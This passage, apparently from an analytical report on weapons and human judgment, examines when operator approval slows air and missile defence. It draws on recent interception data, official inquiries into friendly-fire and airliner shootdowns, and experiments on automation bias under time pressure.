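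The 10 seconds also leave out any delay before the operator notices a request. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), a study of people supervising several drones, Cummings and Mitchell estimated that such delays cut an operator's capacity by 36 per cent, even when the operator had to act only on exceptions. A loss of that size would reduce the eight approvals to five. Changing from approval to a veto would not remove the delays, because an operator with a veto acts only on exceptions.

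An operator can also approve a whole group at once. If a dozen tracks approach from the same direction at the same speed, the operator might check them together in 15 seconds. The four channels could still start 16 engagements in the remaining 65 seconds. In the supersonic case only 4 seconds would remain, which is enough to start all four channels. The danger is that the operator would approve firing on a friendly jet in the group along with the missiles.

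Approval adds no delay for a single missile if the operator considers the track during the 10 seconds that the earlier time budgets allowed for the system to confirm it and prepare the shot. For a group this helps little, because each later approval still takes 10 seconds, and the operator approves shots at nine missiles instead of eight.

Early warning helps much more. Suppose an airborne radar detects the subsonic missiles at 150 km, and the ship can launch only once they are within 30 km. The operator has 400 seconds before the first launch, enough for 40 approvals. Once the missiles are in range, the four channels could start only about 20 engagements, so removing the person would not allow any more. The operator would have to keep checking the approved tracks, since new evidence might show that one is a friendly aircraft.

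### When interceptors run out

In the earlier example of interceptors that hit 70 per cent of the time, checking the first shot before firing a second cut the average number fired at each missile from two to 1.3. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats* (Atkinson and Kress, 2025) extends this kind of calculation to a series of targets and a limited stock.

A ship with 32 interceptors could meet 20 missiles this way, using about 26 interceptors and letting about two missiles through. If it fired two at each missile without waiting, it would run out after 16 missiles, and about five would get through, including four it never fired at. A slow approval that forces the ship to fire in pairs can therefore let more missiles through later in the attack.

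### Decoys and false tracks

Decoys and false tracks also take up the operator's time. If a radar produces one false track a minute and the operator spends 10 seconds on each, false tracks take up a sixth of the operator's time.

Suppose eight missiles arrive with 24 decoys that look the same on the screen. An operator who approves eight tracks in 80 seconds will on average pick two missiles and six decoys. An automatic system that engages 16 tracks will on average pick four missiles and 12 decoys. Removing the operator gets two more missiles engaged but uses eight more interceptors.

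The result changes if the operator can recognise a decoy, for instance from a camera image, and dismiss it in 3 seconds. One missile and three decoys then take 19 seconds, so the operator can approve about four missiles in 80 seconds. That matches the automatic system's four missiles but uses a quarter of the interceptors. A computer that recognised decoys equally well would do better, because it could send all its interceptors at missiles.

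Russia appears to launch swarms of drones and cruise missiles partly to saturate Ukraine's defences and distract radar operators before ballistic missiles follow, according to a Bloomberg analysis in The Straits Times, *Ukraine now struggles to intercept ballistic missiles, data show*. Many of the drones may be decoys. Ukraine's Air Force counted 464 drones in one night in November 2025, of which only about 250 were of the Shahed attack type, according to *Massive Russian attack on Ukraine’s critical infrastructure*.

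### The large attacks of 2025 and 2026

The defenders supplied the figures in the table. Ukraine's come from its Air Force, as reported in The Insider's *Russian forces launch record 1,400 drones at Ukraine over 24 hours*, UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 79 Kh-101 and Kalibr cruise missiles* and the Bloomberg analysis. The United Arab Emirates' figures appear in Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran’s Counterattack*.

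| Attack | Launched | Result, by the defender's count |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 13–14 May 2026 | 1,428 drones, 56 missiles | 1,362 drones (95%) and 41 missiles (73%) stopped |
| Ukraine, 5–6 July 2026 | 23 ballistic missiles, 6 other fast missiles | None stopped |
| Ukraine, 19–20 November 2026 | 404 drones, 84 cruise missiles, up to 20 ballistic missiles | 380 drones (94%), 79 cruise missiles (94%) and 3 ballistic or other fast missiles stopped |
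| United Arab Emirates, first three days of the 2026 Iran war | 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles, 8 cruise missiles | 44 drones and no missiles hit the country |

Such totals don't show how busy any one crew was. The May attack averaged about one drone a minute across the whole country and many crews, but drones come in waves, and some crews must have faced far more than others. Ukraine also counts drones that lose their way under electronic jamming as stopped, and jamming doesn't need a fire-control channel.

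Both sides' interception claims need care. Russia's Defence Ministry said it had intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November, but The Kyiv Independent could not verify the figure (*Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*, 2026). The Gulf states' top joint official said they had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones by June (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeated some Gulf states' reported interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent with the words "if true".

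Ukraine's Air Force reported stopping 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November 2026 but did not disclose how many were launched. The independent research group Frontline Data Lab estimated that 331 were launched, which implies an interception rate of about 8 per cent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

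The main cause in these accounts is a shortage of interceptors. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that, according to Financial Times sources, nearly every Russian ballistic missile got through because Patriot launchers were empty. President Zelensky said Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot interceptors a month. A defence usually needs two or three for each ballistic missile, so 12 would cover about four to six. By the independent estimate, Russia was launching roughly 120 fast missiles a month. Faster approval could not have closed that gap. The Bloomberg analysis also found that Ukraine's interception rates broadly rose after announced deliveries, though it attributed some of the recent decline to larger Russian salvos.

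Missiles also get through because of gaps in coverage. Ukraine has too few Patriot batteries to shield every city, and most of its other systems cannot replace them against ballistic missiles, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Where no capable battery is in range, operators have no shot to approve.

The drone figures suggest that speed matters more than numbers. Ukraine stopped 94 per cent of a record 8,150 drones in May 2026, but only 87 per cent of 5,990 in November, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026). Between those months, Russia began sending jet-powered drones in large numbers. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reported that during one week in late November, the defenders stopped 77 per cent of the jet-powered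 drones and 91 per cent of the slower types. Journalists quoted in *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* blame a lack of interceptor drones fast enough to catch the jet-powered ones. Faster drones also leave less time for approval, and the published rates don't show how much each factor contributed.

In the Gulf, analysts worried most about interceptor stocks. The Jerusalem Post reported estimates by JINSA, a Washington think tank, that the Emirates and Kuwait may have used about 75 per cent of their Patriot interceptors and Bahrain 87 per cent. Early in the war, Gulf officials insisted that they were well supplied, according to Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026). JINSA analysts also found, in *The Eroding Shield* (2026), that Iranian strikes on radars and their links to interceptor batteries had weakened detection and warning.

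Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield* reports that Israel's military acknowledged a fall in its interception rate during the June 2025 war with Iran, from an initial 90 to 95 per cent to about 86 per cent overall. Larger salvos cannot explain the fall, because Iran had turned to smaller waves, fired from more places at varying intervals. Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Israel also chose to let some missiles hit civilian areas to save interceptors for strategic sites. Those missiles count as having got through the defence, even though a slow response was not the reason.

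None of these accounts lists slow approval as a cause. That is weak evidence that approval caused little delay, because armies seldom publish how long their crews took to decide, and some crews may already have been using automatic modes. It is better evidence that other shortages alone were severe enough to let many missiles through.

### When approval is unaffordable

The case for dropping individual approval is strongest when a defence has plenty of cheap interceptors. According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*, approving every intercept in a saturation drone attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. It cites Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone as a weapon that needs no such approval.

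Suppose 100 drones arrive together at 50 m/s and the radar detects them 10 km away, which leaves about two and a half minutes. The defenders have 100 interceptor drones that steer themselves, so guidance channels no longer limit the number of shots. One operator can approve only 15 shots in that time, leaving 85 attackers with no interceptor sent against them. The approval step accounts for almost all of the attackers that get through.

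Seven operators could approve all 100 shots if they divided the targets without overlap. An army that can field 100 interceptor drones can probably find seven operators for one site, though perhaps not for hundreds of sites every night. Against 100 supersonic missiles with 19 seconds each, individual approval becomes impractical because the defence would need 100 operators and 100 free channels.

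American commanders expect attacks to approach this size. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, wants systems that can identify a threat and choose the weapon themselves, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). He expected drone swarms to overwhelm current defences soon, but he emphasised adding sensors, intelligence and people more than autonomy.

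The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues more broadly that a cycle with a person at the "decide" step runs at human speed. That is true only when the person is the slowest part. If all the channels are busy for another 15 seconds, taking 10 seconds to approve the next target causes no delay.

The approval step therefore does more harm than good only if attackers arrive faster than all the available operators can approve shots at them, singly or in groups, and with too little warning for approval in advance. The defence must also have channels and interceptors that sit unused while it waits for approval. Ukraine's Patriot batteries in late 2026 fail that last condition, while a ship with full launchers under a supersonic attack could meet them all. Finally, the computer must rarely mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, or firing without approval will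 stop more missiles but also shoot down some friendly aircraft.

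## Why have air defences shot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Official inquiries into mistaken shootdowns can be used to test the claims that a person is too slow for air defence and that a machine cannot tell friend from foe. Investigators could compare what the radar recorded with what the crew believed, and sometimes establish how long the crew had to decide. But the inquiries are limited as evidence because armed forces mostly investigated themselves and kept some of their findings secret.

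### The Tornado, March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The second Tornado had just begun its descent and was about 5,500 metres up when a Patriot interceptor hit it, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, none of which concerned the accuracy of the radar. The trouble began when the jet started down towards the base and its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The screen then showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

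Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer labels anything descending towards the radar at between 250 and 1,200 m/s as an anti-radiation missile. It would mislabel a jet that starts its descent at 280 m/s. If all the enemy's missiles dive at more than 600 m/s, raising the lower limit to 500 m/s excludes the jet and still identifies every missile. But if intelligence about the enemy's missiles is wrong, the higher limit could let a slower one through.

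The crew had few ways to check the label. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The crew lacked the wider air picture, and the board thought that having it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The battery sent an encrypted Mode 4 query and got no reply. It could not send a query in Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes.

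The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they may not have mattered. A power failure probably stopped the Tornado from answering IFF questions, and if it shut down the whole transponder, the jet could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The fault may also have begun hours before the shootdown. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches in flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the jet answered any IFF question during the mission.

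If the crew had waited longer within its one minute, the computer would probably have corrected the label. Had the missile been real, the delay would have meant intercepting it closer in. In the earlier example of a 900 m/s missile detected 60 km away, waiting 30 of the 52 available seconds would have brought the intercept about 13 km closer and still left time to fire. The crew's training encouraged firing over waiting, because it had concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on the specific Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

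U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, investigated and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and that the failed transponder had caused the misidentification, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation found no negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, but said the rules themselves were a cause, because they did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.

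*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis (McCarthy, 2013), uses the case to argue that a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe if the parts interact badly. The Tornado fits that argument fairly well, because only the transponder failed, and the computer and crew then did what their designers and trainers had intended. The approach is less useful for deciding what to fix first, since it finds faults at every level. It helps more to ask which changes would have prevented the shot. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have, and so would criteria tight enough to exclude the jet's descent.

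### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the Information Coordination Center, the headquarters that directed the batteries. The center also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected the same jet and mistook it for a missile heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Two interceptors destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

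Central Command found that each report had increased confidence in the others, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But the reports may not have been independent. If the same thing fooled both the rear and forward batteries, the second report added almost no evidence, yet the people at the center would have felt just as sure as if it had.

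Central Command's public summary, released after 20 months, did not explain what had fooled the batteries. They mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, which is odd because ballistic missiles are the targets easiest to tell from aircraft by speed, height and path. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested that the batteries stood so close together that some received echoes of their neighbours' signals. The computers could then have created false targets and matched them with real aircraft. This would explain how a jet could be labelled a ballistic missile, and why several batteries might make the same mistake. But Postol was working from outside, and the Army published nothing that would confirm or refute his explanation.

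It is also unclear whether a person fired the two missiles. The Washington Post reported that the center ordered their launch. But according to the summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors then launched. The summary added that soldiers had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status. If the battery was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready could have been enough for the computer to fire. Soon after the shootdown, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that he expected investigators to look closely at the automated mode (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*).

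If the computer was following the jet itself, more time would probably have helped. In half a minute, a jet at 250 m/s covers 7.5 km in level flight, while a ballistic missile at 1,500 m/s covers 45 km and falls steeply. But a crew facing a real ballistic missile may not have half a minute. In the earlier example, a missile detected one minute from impact left 14 seconds for approval. White had less time than that, according to his father, who said the Navy told him that White saw two flashes as the missiles launched and tried to evade them, and that they reached him in under ten seconds.

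### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 mistakenly fired on a Patriot battery. The battery's radar had locked on to the F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot responded with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. Coyle thought the pilot probably knew that a ground radar was tracking him but may not have known whose it was.

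The Air Force called the attack an accident, but some of its pilots were less apologetic. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, quotes one who was glad to have one fewer radar aimed at him. Lambeth describes pilots who dropped chaff (strips that create false radar echoes), manoeuvred hard and called radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. These reactions add to the danger, because a jet that turns hard and dives looks less like a friendly aircraft on its way home.

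### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board studied all three incidents. Patriot's tasks in that war were to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no role against aircraft, so both shootdowns happened because computers and crews misidentified aircraft as missiles.

The ratio of friendly flights to Iraqi missiles matters more than any single fault. Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,000 flights, an error rate that few classifiers match in a laboratory. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven objects they shot at as missiles were friendly jets.

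The panel identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 was unreliable, and panel members were puzzled that the military had never found the will to fix it. The second was that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis warships did not share a common picture. The links and software needed to pass data between these systems and match their tracks did not exist, though planners tended to assume this was happening. A battery could be "very much alone", with only a weak connection even to its own battalion. The third was Patriot's own design, including its displays, software and largely automatic way of operating.

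A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the panel had confirmed that the system performed as designed. This is compatible with the panel's complaint that the design did not suit that war. Coyle thought operators could have more say in each shot without adding much time. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that a strong reaction would slow future operations, and he argued that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Those lives belong in the comparison, though nobody knows where the nine missiles would have landed.

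According to Trench Art, commanders had already barred crews from using fully automatic mode during the war. The ban Hawley described, on any firing without Air Force approval, was stricter. Trench Art says commanders also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Unencrypted replies are easier for an enemy to imitate, but Iraq's air force was not flying, so the added risk was small.

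A ban on automatic mode might have saved White, if the launcher that killed him fired on its own, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because a missile crew decided to fire at it. In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced further changes to hardware, software and tactics, including satellite radios for the battalion coordination centers. The radios address the isolation of the crew that shot down the Tornado, which had only one symbol to go on and no second opinion.

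### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Two decades later the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake, with a person clearly in charge of the decision. The ship was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December 2024, Truman's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. As the jets came back to land, Gettysburg fired an interceptor at a Super Hornet serving as a tanker and, about a minute later, another at a second Super Hornet.

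The tanker's crew watched the interceptor rise and at first assumed it was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and both survived. The other jet's crew lit their afterburners, kept their hands on the ejection handles and saw the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times, which read the Navy's investigation.

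The cruiser's operators did not know about the IFF fault, and there was trouble with the radar aircraft overhead. TWZ reported that the ship had also reduced the coverage of its own main radar until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land. The data link that should have shown friendly jets on the cruiser's screens was down from about six until just after nine in the evening, and had been failing for weeks.

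The cruiser's crew therefore had little evidence that the jets were friendly, and a strong reason to think they were not, because people on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The jets were tagged "unknown", and the ship then identified the tanker as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those the Houthis had been firing. Part of the confusion arose because commanders decided late to have some returning strike jets hunt drones and missiles. The captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to object.

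The strike group's military lawyer noticed almost at once, at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, that a track others had labelled a cruise missile carried friendly symbols. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order in the first half-minute might have spared the second crew its near miss. TWZ reported that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear some calls to stop.

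It is harder to say whether more time before the first shot would have helped. A captain has a little over a minute to respond once a subsonic cruise missile comes over the ship's horizon. A jet about to land on a carrier slows to roughly 70 m/s, less than a third of such a missile's speed, so further tracking would have given evidence that the aircraft was not a missile. But the investigators concluded that the shot was wrong on the information Hodges already had, and that his team had failed to help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. They judged the decision neither responsible nor prudent, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it.

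The Navy's summary, in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, attributes the shootdown more to people and training than to equipment. It cites too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members who challenge a superior's mistake) and poor cohesion in the group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier and had not helped plan that night's strikes. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

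A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected the whole surface fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives. It relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the public version of its investigation, so outsiders can't judge whether the fixes match the causes.

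In February 2024, in the same waters, the German frigate Hessen had fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone it could not identify, and both missed.

### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis system had recorded the flight accurately. A US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the tapes and found that the aircraft had climbed steadily after take-off, stayed in its airway and sent a civil Mode 3 code.

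The crew in the ship's combat information center thought they saw a "descending F-14 on a strike attack", according to Steven Wills, a former naval officer quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). Shortly before the launch, crew members reported the aircraft at about 7,800 feet, descending and speeding up. It was actually at about 12,000 feet and climbing.

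The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 partly because of IFF. An operator reported a Mode 2 reply, which only military aircraft send, and linked it to an Iranian fighter. According to the inquiry, he had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport after the airliner had flown on, and so picked up the reply of a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor looked in an airline timetable but did not find the flight, which had taken off 27 minutes late. The ship also sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that the Airbus could not receive.

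The captain, Will Rogers, had nearly four minutes between first learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, far longer than the 19 seconds in the earlier supersonic example. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the altitude again. The displays made this harder because the large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on small screens and work out the trend themselves. Fogarty's team thought stress and a fixed expectation of attack had distorted what the crew reported. The crew had misreported correct data from the computer, the reverse of the Tornado case.

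The Iranian unit that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 did not have correct data, although the case is sometimes described as if it did. On 8 January 2020 the unit fired two missiles from a short-range system at the Boeing just after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but had left its airspace open to airliners.

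According to Iran's civil aviation investigators, the unit had moved that night and its operators had not realigned the radar to north afterwards, so its bearings were wrong by just over 100 degrees. The radar could still measure range and speed correctly, but an aircraft 15 km away would have appeared about 24 km from its true position, flying on the wrong heading. An airliner climbing out of the international airport looked like an object approaching Tehran from the southwest. The Revolutionary Guards said the operator took it for a cruise missile.

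The operator then tried to report the target to his command but could not get through. His orders required approval before firing, and he fired without it. A Guards commander claimed that he had ten seconds to decide. The aircraft had been in the air for little more than two minutes when the first missile reached it, so he can't have had longer than that. A minute's delay with a working radio would very likely have saved the flight, since air traffic controllers knew what it was. The main source for what the operator saw is his own commanders, and Canada, which lost 55 citizens, rejected the Iranian account as incomplete.

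Researchers often group these two cases with Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, as the chapter on operators in *Meaning-less Human Control* does. A missile shot down that airliner over eastern Ukraine in 2014. International investigators have never established what the launch crew saw or believed, so the case does little to distinguish one cause from another.

### Kuwait, March 2026

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within a short time of each other. All six airmen ejected safely. Iran was attacking with aircraft, drones and ballistic missiles at the time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), issued the same day, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, a term that suggested ground-based missile batteries.

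Within a day or so, suspicion moved to a Kuwaiti fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. In June, anonymous sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still named a Kuwaiti fighter. In September, Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

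No official inquiry appears to have published its findings, so what the pilot knew is mostly guesswork. The pilot is unlikely to have mistaken an F-15E for a drone on radar, because the jet is more than five times as long as a one-way drone and flies several times as fast. The pilot could more easily have mistaken it for an Iranian fighter, which is similar in size and speed. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a fighter crew should first send an IFF query and then, if no friendly reply comes, go and look at the aircraft. Whether the Americans' transponders were on is still unclear, but he said the lack of a reply alone would not justify a shot.

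Some evidence suggests that the Kuwaiti pilot was close enough to check the target by eye. Images show one F-15E falling with both tail fins missing, which fits a heat-seeking missile fired from behind. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show an attack within visual range, though nobody has confirmed that it is genuine. If it is, a lack of time is a poor explanation for three separate shots. The pilot may have been understandably nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

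Identifying aircraft by sight does not reliably prevent these mistakes either. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and shot them down, killing 26 people.

The F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 may have been mistaken for a missile. One theory, which La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* takes from the New York Times, is that another F-16 was aiming at an Iranian cruise missile and locked on to the jet instead. The lost jet may have been chasing the same missile. Pilots in the strait fly close to drones and missiles, which makes it "hard to tell what's what", an unnamed American official said in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026), and near misses between friendly aircraft are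 common there. Investigators have not ruled out an Iranian missile or a mechanical failure. Iran's armed forces blamed another American F-16, but a semi-official Iranian news agency credited the Iranian army, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter*.

### The causes compared

In every case with a published inquiry, the defenders had lost identity data or attached it to the wrong aircraft, so none was purely a failure of radar to tell an aircraft from a missile. Often a controller, a neighbouring unit or an officer on another ship had the information needed to identify the aircraft. This suggests that better communications would help more than finer radar, but the sample is biased towards that conclusion. Inquiries study shots later recognised as mistakes, and investigators find a broken radio more easily than a doubtful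 threshold in a classified program.

A person also took part in every one of these decisions, although a launcher in automatic mode may have shot down the F/A-18. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, questioned the widespread belief that human control over firing is enough to prevent mistaken engagements. These cases support that doubt, but they can't show whether people make more such mistakes than computers would, because nobody holds inquiries into the friendly aircraft that crews decided not to shoot at.

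| Case | Sensor limits | Software criteria | Lost identity data | Procedure | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A descending jet moved somewhat like a diving missile | Very broad missile criteria | Dead transponder, no Mode 1 codes, no wider air picture | Doctrine of firing early; return route ignored the batteries | Crew trusted the label |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Possibly false targets from neighbouring radars | Ballistic missile label, never explained | Poor IFF across the force | Soldiers broke the rules for launch status | Two batteries and a center reinforced one another |
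| Gettysburg, 2024 | Reduced radar coverage on the ship, faulty radar overhead | Aegis software faults that affected IFF | IFF and data link both unreliable | Little joint training; no cease-fire for almost five minutes | Crew believed all the jets had landed |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | None of importance | None of importance | A military reply matched to the wrong aircraft | Most warnings on a frequency the airliner could not hear | Crew reported a descent that never happened |
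| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Bearings wrong after a missed realignment | None known | No contact with command | Open airspace; shot without the required approval | Operator took an airliner for a cruise missile |
| Kuwait, 2026 (no published inquiry) | Unlikely | Unknown | Unclear whether the jets' IFF was on | Visual check missed or failed | Pilot reportedly fired three times |

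## Does a person with seconds to decide make the decision better?

Inquiries into mistaken shootdowns can't settle whether people improve the decision. Experiments come closer, because the experimenter knows the right answer and can count both false alarms and missed threats. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to depend on whether people can check the computer's answer or only agree with it.

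### Supervising a system that is nearly always right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. An operator may approve a shot at a jet because the computer has wrongly labelled it a missile, or may fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because a machine gave it, is *algorithm aversion*.

More reliable systems can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. After agreeing with many correct labels, a crew has little reason to check the next one carefully.

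After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led a study of the question, concluded that people are very poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it well. When something goes wrong, a person who has only been watching takes longer to notice it and to work out what to do.

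Supervisors also lose skill, because the computer does most of the work. The Army made this worse after the 1991 Gulf War, when it trusted Patriot so much that it reduced its crews' training and experience. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training. The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not lengthened training by much, that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar misidentifications still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated.

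Hawley's account is personal, and he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has some stake in having been right. Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which catalogues 28 systems that at least sixty countries have used. They argue that operators have moved from controlling these weapons to monitoring them, with too little time, training or understanding to overrule the computer. But their evidence about crews comes from a handful of shootdowns, which can show how supervision fails but not how often. They also rely heavily on Hawley for the Patriot cases, so the two works are not fully independent evidence.

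### Experiments on advice under time pressure

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task similar to an air-defence decision. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wings and tail of a pictured aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

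People with some background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Harder rounds, with less time or more of the aircraft hidden, raised switching by only about 3 percentage points. But in untimed practice, participants got only 2.65 pictures out of five right on average, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had no sound judgement of their own to give up when they followed the AI.

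Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training helped, though they can't prove it.

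They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate the distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). In many of those rounds the AI must have agreed with an answer that was already right, and a cadet who kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

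A rough correction is possible if we assume that half the advice was correct and that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice. On those assumptions, they accepted about half of the corrections they needed and gave up a right answer for a wrong one about a tenth of the time. That is fairly good for people with seconds to look.

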